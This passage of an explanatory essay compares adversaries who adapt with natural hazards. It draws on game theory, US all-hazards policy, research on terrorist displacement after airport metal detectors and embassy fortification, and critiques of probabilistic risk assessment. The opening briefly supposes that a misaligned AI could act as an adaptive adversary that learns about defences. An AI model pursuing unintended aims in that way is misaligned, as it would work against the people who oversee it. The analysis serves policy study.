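# Preparing for adversaries that adapt, compared with natural hazards

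## How does an adversary that adapts differ from a natural hazard?

A natural hazard, such as an earthquake or a storm, happens regardless of what defenders plan or know. An adaptive adversary learns about defences and changes its timing, target, method or effort in response. Terrorist groups are the standard example, but thieves, hackers and hostile armies also fit the definition. AI safety researchers now ask whether it could also include a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

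A water-treatment plant on a riverbank can face both floods and sabotage. Suppose its managers publish their flood plan. When the river reaches four metres, staff move the spare pumps to a shed on higher ground, and at five metres they shut the plant down and leave. Publishing the plan doesn't change when the next flood arrives or how high it rises, but it could help a saboteur plan an attack. He would know that the pumps will be moved to a shed, which may have a weaker lock than the pump hall, and that the site will be empty after the shutdown. He could even tamper with the river gauge so that a false reading makes staff shut the plant down and cut off the city's water.

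An adversary can change his plans because of what he learns about a defence, whereas a defence affects a natural hazard only physically. A wall around an industrial site keeps floodwater out and may push it onto the opposite bank, but it would do the same if nobody knew it was there. A saboteur may go elsewhere after seeing only a published drawing of the wall. Brown and Cox (2011) make the same distinction in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. (Probabilistic risk assessment is an engineering method that assigns probabilities to events and multiplies them by their consequences.) They write that earthquakes and tornadoes hit places by chance, whereas an attacker may look at how the defender has spent money and use that to decide where to strike.

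The difference also affects what people can learn from the past. An engineer with a long series of gauge readings can estimate fairly well how often a river will rise above four metres, as long as the climate and the catchment stay roughly the same. A list of past break-ins is a weaker guide, because burglars chose those doors when the locks were different and may choose others now.

### Moves and replies

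In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a player's best response is the action that serves that player best, given what the other player does. If the guards watch only the main gate, the saboteur's best response may be to come by boat. The guards also have best responses to what the saboteur does, but a natural hazard such as a river has none, because no outcome is better or worse for it.

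An attacker may respond to a defence without switching targets. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, list the attacker's decisions: when to attack, which targets to attack, and how much effort to put into each. These choices presumably depend on how much the attacker values the damage, what resources he has and what else he could do with them. Not attacking can therefore be a best response. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making it look not worth attempting, and it has no counterpart in flood defence.

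Much depends on what each side knows of the other's choice before making its own. In a sequential game the attacker sees the defender's choice before acting, as when a saboteur notes a new fence and then picks where to strike. In a simultaneous game neither side sees the other's choice, as when the saboteur chooses a night without knowing the guards' rota and the guards draw up the rota without knowing which night he will choose. Zhuang and Bier point out that the simultaneous model still applies when the two sides decide at different times, so long as neither knows the other's decision when making its own. Fences take months to build and are easy to see, so decisions about them mostly belong to sequential games.

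Defenders who cannot forecast the attacker can use minimax, which means choosing the plan whose worst-case loss is smallest. Suppose guarding only the pumps risks up to ten days without water, guarding only the control room risks up to eight, and splitting the guards risks up to five. The minimax planner splits the guards. A saboteur who wants the longest outage will try to bring about the worst case. Nothing directs a river towards it, so a cautious planner who might apply the same rule to floods can easily overspend.

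A mixed strategy means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. For example, a guard might roll a die each evening and watch the river side only on a five or a six. A saboteur who knows the odds still can't tell where the guard will be that night. Deciding at random whether to close the floodgates would have no such benefit, because a flood doesn't adapt to the defender's plans.

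### What full adaptation requires

The saboteur is a fully adaptive adversary only if his aim conflicts with the managers' and he has information about the defences, alternatives, and time to switch between them. Real opponents often do not meet one of these four conditions, and what a planner should expect then depends on which one is missing.

People whose aims do not conflict with the plan can know it without doing harm, and their knowledge may help. Neighbours who read the flood plan, for example, learn which road to keep clear. A careless contractor can do as much damage as a saboteur, but he does not look for gaps in the fence, so past accident rates remain a reasonable guide to the risk he poses. The conflict can also be partial. A thief who wants copper cable has no interest in cutting off the water, and the managers might protect the supply by storing the cable somewhere else. Some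 conflicts are too weak to matter. Zhuang and Bier allow for targets that never interest the attacker, however poorly defended, and spending money to protect these from attack has no benefit.

An opponent who lacks information about the defences chooses a target based on what he already believed. A new lock he doesn't know about may stop him when he reaches it, but it won't make him choose a different target. Brown and Cox add that the contrast with natural hazards is also weaker when an attacker can do research but the research cannot change his estimates of success by much. A forecast that he will pick whatever looked best at the outset can then be correct, and so can a decision to concentrate the defence there. It is hard to keep an attacker completely ignorant, however, because even a saboteur who has never seen the plan can watch the gates, talk to former staff, or reason that the managers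 will guard most heavily whatever they value most.

An adversary with no other way to attack can change little, however much it learns. If an embittered employee can do harm only with one password, cancelling it ends the threat, much as a sound wall ends the threat from any flood below a certain height. If he has a second way in, cancelling the password may only move the attack. Security researchers call this displacement, meaning that attacks shift to another target, time or method after defenders protect one.

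A saboteur who is already inside the fence when the guards change their routine can only carry on or run, and at that point it is the defenders who adapt. Zhuang and Bier exclude this case as a matter of real-time tactics, such as catching an attacker in the act. Brown and Cox, by contrast, describe an attacker who waits for a day when his chance of success passes a threshold he has set. The higher the threshold, the longer he waits and the more likely he is to succeed when he attacks. Managers can therefore learn little from a quiet year at the site, since an attacker may be waiting or nobody may be interested.

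All four conditions come in degrees, so it seems more useful to ask how far a given opponent could adapt to a given measure than whether it counts as an adversary that adapts. A group with good information and a single bomb, for example, may be almost unable to respond to one defence but able to respond easily to another.

### Bacteria and levees

Some cases, such as bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, fit neither description well. Bacteria adapt through selection, whereas the saboteur adapts by choice. In a large population, a few bacteria happen to carry a mutation or a gene that lets them survive the drug. The drug kills most of the others, the survivors multiply, and the next course of treatment works less well, which on a hospital ward can look much like an opponent learning.

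Selection has no foresight. It acts only through drugs that the bacteria have actually met, so a hospital could publish its prescribing policy for the next ten years without helping them. It also acts only on variants that already exist. Doctors use this when they prescribe several drugs together for tuberculosis, since a bacterium that happens to resist all of them is far rarer than one that resists any single drug. A human opponent who heard of a four-part defence could prepare for all four parts before making a first attempt. But with billions of organisms and short generations, selection can still produce resistance to a drug that took chemists years to develop, and a planner who checks only for hostile intent will overlook that threat.

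Levees raise another complication, which geographers call the levee effect. When a town builds a levee, the frequent small floods stop, and people who now think the land is safe build houses on it. A large flood that eventually comes over the top may then do more damage than it would have done to empty fields. The residents' response to the levee increased the exposure, meaning the people and property in harm's way, but did not change the rain that feeds the river.

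The town's flood losses can therefore rise after it builds a defence, just as losses from attacks might rise after badly chosen security spending. The remedies differ, however. Residents do not want a flood, so officials can tell them how much risk remains behind the levee and hope that some will build elsewhere. Telling a saboteur where the waterworks are still vulnerable could help the saboteur attack them.

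### Why governments took up the question

For a long time, American emergency planners organised their work around what disasters have in common. In his *Federal Emergency Management Agency Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan* (June 1978), President Carter proposed merging five agencies into a new one, FEMA. He told Congress that most state and local governments had already combined their emergency work on an "all hazard" basis to take advantage of the similarities between emergencies. All-hazards planning means building general capabilities meant to serve whatever the cause of the emergency, such as a siren network that can warn a town of either a tornado or a missile.

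Carter argued for the merger largely on grounds of economy. Officials had developed communications, warning, evacuation and public education systems for a possible nuclear attack, and he wanted to use them in natural and accidental disasters too. He saw no need for a separate set of federal skills used only in catastrophes. The merger would save $10 million to $15 million a year.

All-hazards planning developed with enemies in mind, and part of its equipment came from preparing for nuclear war. The work it pooled across hazards was mainly warning people and dealing with the aftermath. Carter kept the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council overseeing civil defence so that it would stay compatible with nuclear strategy. He had FEMA plan how to reduce the consequences of major terrorist incidents, but left responsibility for reacting to the incidents themselves with the agencies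 that already had it.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 made that arrangement look incomplete. The official commission on the attacks concluded that terrorists analyse defences and plan accordingly, and federal money shifted towards preparing for terrorism. *Homeland Security* (2005), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, put grants to state and local governments at $11.3 billion over four years, primarily for terrorism. In the 2005 budget year, almost three-quarters of grant money for first responders (police, fire crews, medics) went to programmes with an explicit terrorism focus. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the new Department of Homeland Security used for planning were attacks. Its officials told the auditors that they worried less about natural disasters because they could plan for them using extensive experience, actuarial data and knowledge of seasonal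 patterns, and had nothing comparable for terrorism.

But the auditors found that most of the preparation was the same for attacks and natural hazards. Of the 36 capabilities on the department's list, 30 applied to every kind of emergency, including search and rescue, evacuation and firefighting. One expert described the response at the Pentagon on September 11 as five familiar routines at once: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. Five of the other six capabilities concerned prevention, since intelligence may stop an attack but there is no known way to stop a hurricane. The sixth was protecting critical infrastructure.

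The overlap is a good reason to share equipment, but it can obscure the fact that crews have to use the equipment differently. Fire departments had always watched for a second explosion or a falling wall. Fire officials told GAO that after 2001 they also had to consider that someone might have aimed the second explosion at them.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast in late August 2005, less than three weeks after the auditors released their report, and exposed the opposite weakness. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House of Representatives' inquiry into the response, records that New Orleans had asked, unsuccessfully, to spend federal preparedness money on inexpensive flat-bottomed boats for flood rescue. Alabama took part in about 50 exercises a year, and its officials said that federal funding rules required almost all of them to include terrorism. The department's defenders replied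 that cities could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also be useful in an attack, and that local officials had read the rules too narrowly. More broadly, the inquiry criticized officials at all levels as too rigid, saying they seemed to be "waiting for the disaster that fit their plans".

FEMA's training material still cites the two events together as the reason for guarding against all threats and hazards. The events also raised the question for researchers of how to divide a limited budget between protecting against hurricanes and protecting against terrorists. Zhuang and Bier studied this problem, and objected in passing that the all-hazards approach does not explicitly consider the terrorist's own analysis and response.

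American policy has since turned against all-hazards planning for other reasons. The White House declared in its *National Resilience Strategy* (June 2026) that the approach "has reached the limit of its utility". It cited the rising cost of disasters to taxpayers, one-size-fits-all policies designed for isolated emergencies, and a federal government that carries the risk of even routine incidents, but not attackers who adapt to the plans.

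## How far do real attackers adapt to defences?

On 5 January 1973 American airports began checking passengers with metal detectors, and airports elsewhere soon did the same. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that the world had averaged more than 16 hijackings a quarter before then. Hijackings dropped at once and stayed low. Because the detectors made one kind of attack much harder and did nothing about the others, they offer an unusually clear test of displacement, that is, whether would-be hijackers gave up or switched to other kinds of attack.

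The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that without airport metal detectors, there would have been more than 2.7 extra hijackings in the United States every quarter. But as Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) point out in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, he did not account for what terrorists might have done instead of hijacking planes.

### Hijackings and what replaced them

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, followed several kinds of attack side by side. Their data covered transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country, in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression with an intervention term, gives each kind of attack its own equation. In a cut-down version with only hijackings (H) and other hostage-taking (K), and a memory of one quarter, the equations are:

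H(t) = a₁ + b₁H(t−1) + c₁K(t−1) + d₁D(t) + error

K(t) = a₂ + b₂H(t−1) + c₂K(t−1) + d₂D(t) + error

Here t is the quarter, and D is 0 before the detectors arrived and 1 from then on. The b and c terms account for the usual ups and downs, including any tendency for one kind of attack to follow another. The coefficients d₁ and d₂ measure the remaining change in hijackings and in other hostage-taking when D goes from 0 to 1. A negative d₁ with a positive d₂ suggests that terrorists switched from hijackings to other hostage-taking. Each quarter's counts in the model also depend on the previous quarter's, so it gives a long-run effect that includes the first change's effect on later quarters.

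Hijackings fell and other hostage-taking rose, as expected under displacement, but estimates of the size of the shift differ a good deal. Sandler summarises the 1993 results as 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents away from planes and 7 more assassinations. On those figures, the new attacks outnumbered the hijackings that the detectors prevented. Gaibulloev and Sandler report smaller, newer estimates of just over 12 fewer hijackings, with about 4 more hostage incidents at first and just over 5 more in the long run. On these estimates, other hostage-taking would have replaced fewer than half of the prevented hijackings.

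In the same newer work, attacks that killed or injured someone rose by almost 9 a quarter at first and by more than 12 in the long run. Hijackings before 2001 usually hurt few people, so a terrorist who switched from hijackings to bombings or shootings could hurt more people with the same number of attacks.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works against crime, describes a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies of airport security. The reviewers found about 6 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. This is consistent with attackers fully replacing hijackings with other attacks, but also with a modest real benefit obscured by noisy data. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so the five are closer to repeated measurements of one episode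 than to separate tests.

In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, where many American hijackers wanted to go, agreed to prosecute hijackers or send them back. A variable that switches on in the first quarter of 1973 therefore captures the effects of both the agreement and the detectors. It seems unlikely that the agreement explains most of the worldwide fall in hijackings, but it may explain some of it.

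In a second case, the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976. Sandler reports that attacks on American diplomatic targets then fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, while assassinations of diplomats and military staff outside the compounds increased. But Public Safety Canada, a government department, concludes from the pooled research that fortification and other efforts to protect diplomats do not appear to reduce attacks on them. Both could be right if the first finding covers only attacks on embassies and the second also covers attacks on diplomats elsewhere.

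### How four groups got around defences

The time series show that attackers changed what they did, but they don't show how attackers made those changes. The best source on that is probably *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), by Brian Jackson, Peter Chalk, Kim Cragin and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They studied the Provisional IRA in the United Kingdom, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, several Palestinian groups in Israel, and Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist network in Southeast Asia. All of these groups faced governments that used technologies such as surveillance, weapon detectors, barriers, jamming equipment and forensic science to find them or keep them out.

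Some of the groups changed how they worked. The Tamil Tigers, for example, began using attackers who did not fit the profile guards were looking for, and Jemaah Islamiyah relied on forgery to keep moving between countries. Groups also changed their technology. The IRA looked for ways to keep its weapons working despite the security forces' jamming. If neither option was attractive, groups could move their operations to places the defence did not cover, or try to destroy the defence.

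Jackson and his colleagues expect terrorists to find some way of limiting the value of most defences eventually. They still see value in defences, because getting around one uses up a group's money, time and people, and they suggest judging a defence partly by how much it uses up. A system is a poor choice if a government needs years to build it and a group needs a week to defeat it, and a worse one if the group can simply copy the solution from another group. In some cases, a group that has learned to beat a new defence can even end up more dangerous than it was before.

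The RAND cases show what determined groups can do, but not how often attackers do it. All four conflicts involved organisations that had survived heavy pressure long enough to be worth a case study. A group that fell apart when it first met a defence would be unlikely to be included.

### What happens with ordinary crime

Criminologists have far more cases to work with, and their results are more encouraging for defenders. Much of their research is on situational prevention, which makes crime harder or riskier to commit in a particular place, for example with better locks, lighting or cameras. If one housing estate fits new locks, burglars may move to the next estate, or burglaries there may fall too, perhaps because burglars don't know how far the new locks extend. Criminologists call this second effect a diffusion of benefits.

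In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations that allowed them to look for both effects. The evaluations contained 574 observations, since evaluators might check a single project for movement to other streets, times and kinds of crime. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations and diffusion in 27 per cent, so about half showed neither. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain from the measure.

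These percentages are shares of findings, so they do not mean that a quarter of the crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers read each evaluation and recorded whether its evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support a confident answer. The review also left out projects that consisted of targeted policing.

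Later reviews have filled that gap and mostly agree. Bowers, Johnson, Guerette and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, note that displacement is rarely total. Another review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas*, covered 43 studies of areas larger than a few streets and found displacement uncommon there too. Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues (2020), in *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*, found diffusion more likely than displacement when police worked on the causes of crime at particular places.

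The studies with the strongest designs are on hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on the few places with the most crime. The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) summarises 65 studies, 27 of them randomised trials. In these trials, researchers choose by lot which places get extra police, so those places should not differ systematically from the rest. In this research too, crime was more likely to fall in the surrounding area than to move into it.

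The policing studies do not show that economists who study terrorism have exaggerated displacement. A burglar who wants easy money may find the next estate too far away, too unfamiliar or not worth the trouble, whereas an organisation with a political cause can spend a year preparing an attack in another country. Most of the policing studies measure displaced crime only close to the place that police protected, so they could miss crime that moved further away. A measure that stops nine burglars out of ten is also a success even if the tenth goes elsewhere, but if it stopped nine terrorists out of ten, the remaining attacker could still kill many people.

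Several criminologists have applied their methods to terrorism and found less displacement than Enders and Sandler did. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, found that three counterterrorism measures worked, in most cases without moving attacks to other targets, weapons or methods. Safer-Lichtenstein found no displacement and some diffusion after government action against animal-rights and environmental extremists in the United States. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, concluded that tighter security inside the United States after September 11 had not pushed attacks onto American targets abroad.

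Gaibulloev and Sandler read the same period differently. They cite studies in which tighter borders moved transnational attacks from North America and Europe to the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The two findings can coexist, because an attack in Asia need not have an American target. There is also some evidence that attackers adapted in ways that a simple count would miss. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, reports a study in which fatal attacks on American targets abroad rose by 18 per cent after September 2001, even without Iraq and Afghanistan. The share of attacks on other countries' targets that killed someone did not change significantly. On the other hand, Hsu and McDowall found that attacks on airports, airlines and embassies did not become deadlier after governments strengthened security there, as the University at Albany describes in *Can Terror Prevention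 Strategies Backfire?*

### How capable are most terrorists?

A planner also needs to know how many attackers resemble the groups in the RAND book. Mueller and Stewart (2011) argue in *Terror, Security, and Money* that security planners assume terrorists are far more capable than most of them are. Shortly after September 11, they recall, intelligence estimates put as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the United States. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later said that any security expert would have predicted dozens of similar attacks over the following years. Those attacks did not come, but spending on domestic security rose by more than $1 trillion over the decade. They complain that the Department of Homeland Security kept studying how bad an attack would be but hardly ever how likely it was.

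If they are right, adaptation matters less than the RAND cases suggest, because someone who can barely carry out one plan is unlikely to have a second ready when guards block the first. However, the failed forecasts are weaker evidence of incompetence than they seem. The decade could also have had few large attacks because few people wanted to carry them out, or because the new defences stopped or discouraged them.

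Even if the typical plotter is inept, the exceptional one is still a concern, because a few attacks cause a very large share of the deaths. According to Sandler, the September 11 attacks killed about as many people as all transnational terrorism had from 1988 to 2000. The bombings of two American embassies in East Africa caused 291 of the 741 deaths from transnational terrorism in 1998 and almost 5,000 of the 5,952 injuries. Al-Qaeda carried out both operations. Planners can therefore learn little from the average plot about the group most likely to do serious harm.

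But even al-Qaeda had limited options. *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, which Woo wrote for insurers after September 11, describes a network that was good at learning but under such pressure that it increasingly had to take whatever targets it could. It could still raise money for weapons, but people with the skill to develop new ones were becoming scarce. Elaborate plots also needed more people, any of whom the police might catch. I think the concentration of deaths is a good reason to plan for capable groups, but not to assume that they can do anything.

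### Why researchers still disagree

An attacker who looks at a guarded building and goes home leaves no record. If a bomb goes off in another city a month later, the record doesn't show whether he moved his attack there or someone else had planned it all along. Researchers have to compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the defence, and small changes in that estimate can change their finding from displacement to deterrence.

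Researchers must also decide where to look for displaced attacks, which could turn up at another target, in another country or three years later. A study that checks only a few of these possibilities may miss them, while one that checks hundreds will probably find an increase in attacks somewhere by chance.

Governments and attackers also change at the same time, so a change of method after a new defence need not be a response to it. A government posts more guards when it expects trouble, so guards and attacks can increase together even if the guards prevent some attacks. Researchers lack comparable figures on what each country spends on defence against terrorism, as Gaibulloev and Sandler note, so they often compare the years before and after a shock such as September 11. But September 11 also led to a war in Afghanistan and a worldwide hunt for al-Qaeda. In a study of the Israeli–Palestinian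 conflict, *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism* (2010), Clauset, Heger and colleagues argue that competition between armed groups, public opinion and political events can also affect whether groups turn to terrorism.

The choice of dates can mislead too. After American planes bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests rose steeply, then fell sharply within a few quarters. The average over the whole period did not change. Enders and Sandler concluded that terrorists had brought forward attacks they were already planning and then had to rebuild their resources. An analyst could therefore have decided that the raid increased attacks or reduced them, depending on which months they studied.

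Randomised trials would solve many of these problems, but no government will choose at random which embassies to fortify. Public Safety Canada reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The evidence from criminology is better, but it concerns people who probably adapt less than terrorists do.

### When adaptation is more likely

The hijackings show that how far attackers adapt depends heavily on whether they have an alternative. A group that hijacked planes to get hostages could take hostages on the ground, and many apparently did. A man who hijacked a plane to reach Cuba had no reason to seize an embassy instead. Woo compares terrorism to water following the path of least resistance, because attackers move towards the weapons and targets with the fewest obstacles. If so, protecting only one of several similar targets achieves little unless the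 others matter much less. Sandler favours measures that reduce a group's resources, because a group with less money and fewer people has to cut back on every kind of attack.

Crime often drops on the streets around a defended area too, perhaps partly because attackers are unsure where the defence stops. A fixed barrier with obvious edges removes that uncertainty. Sandler observes that once the media report how one group got past a barrier, others can copy the method without having to experiment themselves. The RAND team therefore prefers a mixture of defences that governments can adjust and move as attackers discover the weak points.

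Woo offers a simple model of attackers who wait for security to relax. Security is either relaxed or strict, and a major attack can succeed only while it is relaxed. Each success makes security strict again, after which it slowly erodes. If U is the yearly rate of successful attacks while security is relaxed, and V is the yearly rate at which strict security erodes, the long-run frequency of successful attacks is UV/(U + V). For example, if a successful attack comes on average two years after security relaxes, and strict security lasts four years on average, successful attacks come every six years on average. If the government keeps security strict for eight years instead, the average gap grows to ten years, even though the attackers are just as capable and determined.

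## Why can ordinary risk assessment mislead when the attacker can learn?

A government can't use a long-run average such as Woo's to work out which target or weapon to worry about first. After 2001, American officials turned to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for that purpose. The method took shape in a 1975 study of nuclear power plants, and space engineers later applied it to the Space Shuttle, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends it to advanced AI systems.

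Engineers often begin a risk assessment with an event tree. At a reactor, the tree might start with a burst pipe, then branch on whether the backup pump starts and whether the operator closes the right valve. Each branch has a probability that can depend on the branches before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence, and multiplying the result by the damage at the end gives the path's contribution to the total risk.

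For terrorism, analysts often shorten this to threat times vulnerability times consequence. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, write it as:

Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

P(A), the threat, is the probability of an attack. P(S|A), the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and C is the loss if it does. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack on a port this year at 1 in 100, its chance of success at 1 in 2 and the deaths at 1,000. Multiplying these gives a risk of five expected deaths a year. The analysts can use that number to rank the port against other targets, or estimate how much a new scanner would reduce it.

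An engineer comparing sea walls can use the same P(A), the probability of a storm, for every design. When the threat is an attack, P(A) depends on the attacker's decision, which the attacker may make after learning something the analyst doesn't know.

### The bioterrorism assessment and its critics

A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years. DHS finished its first assessment in 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, to review the method.

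The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the 17-stage event tree that DHS built. In the tree, terrorists chose one of eight kinds of target and one of 28 pathogens, then had to acquire, grow, transport and release the pathogen, while the authorities had several chances to stop them. The tree contained 1,184 scenarios for one pathogen and 192,928 for another. Experts supplied the probabilities, and the main result was a ranking of the pathogens by expected deaths. The tree treated a terrorist's choice of anthrax over plague as a chance event, like whether a pump starts.

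The reviewers objected to this most. The National Research Council committee wrote that, for decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It said analysts should set down what the terrorists want, what they can do and what they can see of the defences, and then calculate what the terrorists would choose. The committee rejected only the "exclusive use" of experts' probabilities for these choices, and it suggested using other models in addition to event trees. But it also told DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it, partly for reasons unrelated to adversaries. For example, DHS had divided all its results by an unpublished constant, so readers could see how the pathogens ranked but not how many deaths to expect from each.

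Five committee members argue in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that experts applying the method before September 11 would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing planes. Multiplying these by the deaths would have produced a tiny number, and officials would have dismissed the risk. This is not a very good argument, because any attack described in enough detail is improbable beforehand, and an analyst who adds up all the possible attacks can still arrive at a large total. The committee's stronger complaint was that terrorists adjust their tactics to exploit weaknesses in the defences, while the probabilities in the tree were based on past events.

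A draft of the review had called PRA, as DHS used it, "the wrong framework" for such risks. DHS (2008) replied that its probabilities already reflected an intelligent adversary, because the intelligence analysts who supplied them had first discussed the terrorists' objectives and reasoning. It said one committee member had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. DHS also reported that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities. That is some reassurance about the arithmetic, but two analyses from one department could easily rest on the same wrong beliefs about terrorists.

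### The case for keeping probabilities

Much the same people then continued the argument in a journal. One of Ezell's co-authors, Steven Bennett, had managed the assessment at DHS. Gerald Brown and Tony Cox, who replied to them, had both sat on the committee.

Ezell and colleagues treat every probability as a statement of belief. An analyst who says that an attack has a 10 per cent chance is reporting what the evidence leads her to expect, and she can do that for a terrorist attack as well as for a valve failure. In practice, the alternative is often vaguer language rather than a better model. In 1951 American intelligence officers called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The State Department took this to mean a chance well below 50 per cent. When the official Sherman Kent asked the officers what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

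They accept that absolute probabilities of attack are very hard to estimate, and suggest asking experts for comparisons, such as whether a "dirty bomb" is more likely than an improvised nuclear device. They also accept that attackers adapt, so they recommend estimating the probabilities for today's defences and again when the defences change. They would keep the old estimates alongside the new ones, because nobody can be sure that the terrorists have noticed the change. With this approach, they write, there is "no fundamental difference" between conditioning a probability on what one knows about terrorists and doing so for a natural hazard.

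The Yugoslavia story is a good reason to prefer numbers to adjectives, but it doesn't show whether the numbers are right. Brown and Cox disputed the claim of no fundamental difference.

### Rankings that defeat or fulfil themselves

Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker gets hold of the list. He carries out the third, because the defender may be ready for the top two and the bottom two may be too hard to pull off. The ranking is now wrong, since the attacks at the top have no chance of happening. Better experts would not help, because he would apply the same rule to their list.

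An attacker who is less sure which attack would work might use the list in the opposite way, trying whatever the defender's experts rate most likely to succeed. The experts would then seem to have predicted his choice accurately, but a list in random order would have predicted it just as well, because he would have tried whatever came first.

Both attackers need to see the ranking or guess what is in it. Brown and Cox give another example in which the problem remains even if the defender keeps the assessment secret.

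### The two-plan example

An attacker can carry out plan A or plan B, but not both. The attacker and the defender both initially estimate that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack would kill a million people if the defender had not prepared for it. The defender can afford to prepare heavily for one plan, which would cut that plan's death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which would cut each plan's toll to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he picks whichever plan looks more likely to work.

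An analyst using PRA in the ordinary way would reason that the attacker will choose B because it looks twice as promising. She sets the probability of attack at 0 for A and 1 for B. With those probabilities, guarding only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives and splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so she recommends guarding B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, perhaps by rehearsing it. There is a 0.6 chance that he learns it will. He then uses B and succeeds. There is a 0.4 chance that he learns it won't, in which case he falls back on A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The chance of a successful attack with A is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The expected savings become:

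Guarding only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

Splitting the defence: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.12 × 800,000) = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000 lives

Splitting is now better than guarding only B by 36,000 lives. Guarding B is worth the same as before, but the attacker now has a second chance, which guarding B does nothing to stop. The margin depends on how likely that second chance is to succeed. If A had less than about a 0.19 chance of success, guarding only B would still be the right decision.

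The analyst goes wrong because she uses her own information to predict a choice that the attacker will make with better information. He learns something about his own plan but never sees the defender's assessment, so keeping it secret would not change the result. He doesn't react to the defences either, because they reduce deaths but not his chance of success.

The formula would still underestimate the deaths if the analyst corrected only the threat figures. Suppose she knows that the attacker will use A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, but leaves the vulnerabilities at 0.3 and 0.6. Without any defence, she would expect (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6) × 1,000,000 = 480,000 deaths. The true figure is 720,000, because the attacker uses B only when he knows it will work. Multiplying separate estimates of threat and vulnerability ignores this correlation between them.

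### Records that point the wrong way

A defender with a long record of past attacks can make a similar mistake. Brown and Cox invent figures for two types of attack, which could be attacks on ports and on railways. Some attackers are elite and the rest are ordinary, but the defender sees only the combined totals.

| Attackers | Successful port attacks | Successful railway attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
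| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each kind of attacker succeeds roughly twice as often against railways as against ports. The totals make ports look about four times as vulnerable as railways only because elite attackers have carried out most of the port attacks. If the defender strengthens the ports and the attackers move to the railways, each group's success rate will nearly double.

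This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. An analyst who could separate the two groups would spot it at once, but a defender who sees only the bottom row has no reason to suspect it. The elite attackers' 91 per cent figure comes from only 11 attempts, which would be weak evidence in real data.

### Choosing without a single probability

In the two-plan example, what the attacker does depends on what he can find out. If he can't do useful research, the attack probabilities are 0 for A and 1 for B. They are the same if research only moves B's chance of success to 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, because B looks better whatever he learns. If he can find out whether B will work, the probabilities are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. If he can find out whether each plan will work, and prefers A when both would, they are 0.3 for A and 0.42 for B, which is the chance that A will fail and B will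 succeed (0.7 × 0.6). In the remaining 28 per cent of cases, he learns that neither plan will work and presumably doesn't attack.

Brown and Cox infer that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he might call off the attack only in that case. By their own figures, attempts are least likely in that case, but deaths are not. The probability of a successful attack is 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72 with research on both plans, 0.72 with research on B alone, and 0.6 with no research. The informed attacker makes fewer attempts because he drops the ones that would have failed.

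A defender who doesn't know what research the attacker can do has no single correct pair of probabilities to use. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists every set of probabilities consistent with what she knows, works out the expected loss from each defence under each set, and picks the defence with the smallest worst case, as in minimax. Their numbers give these expected deaths:

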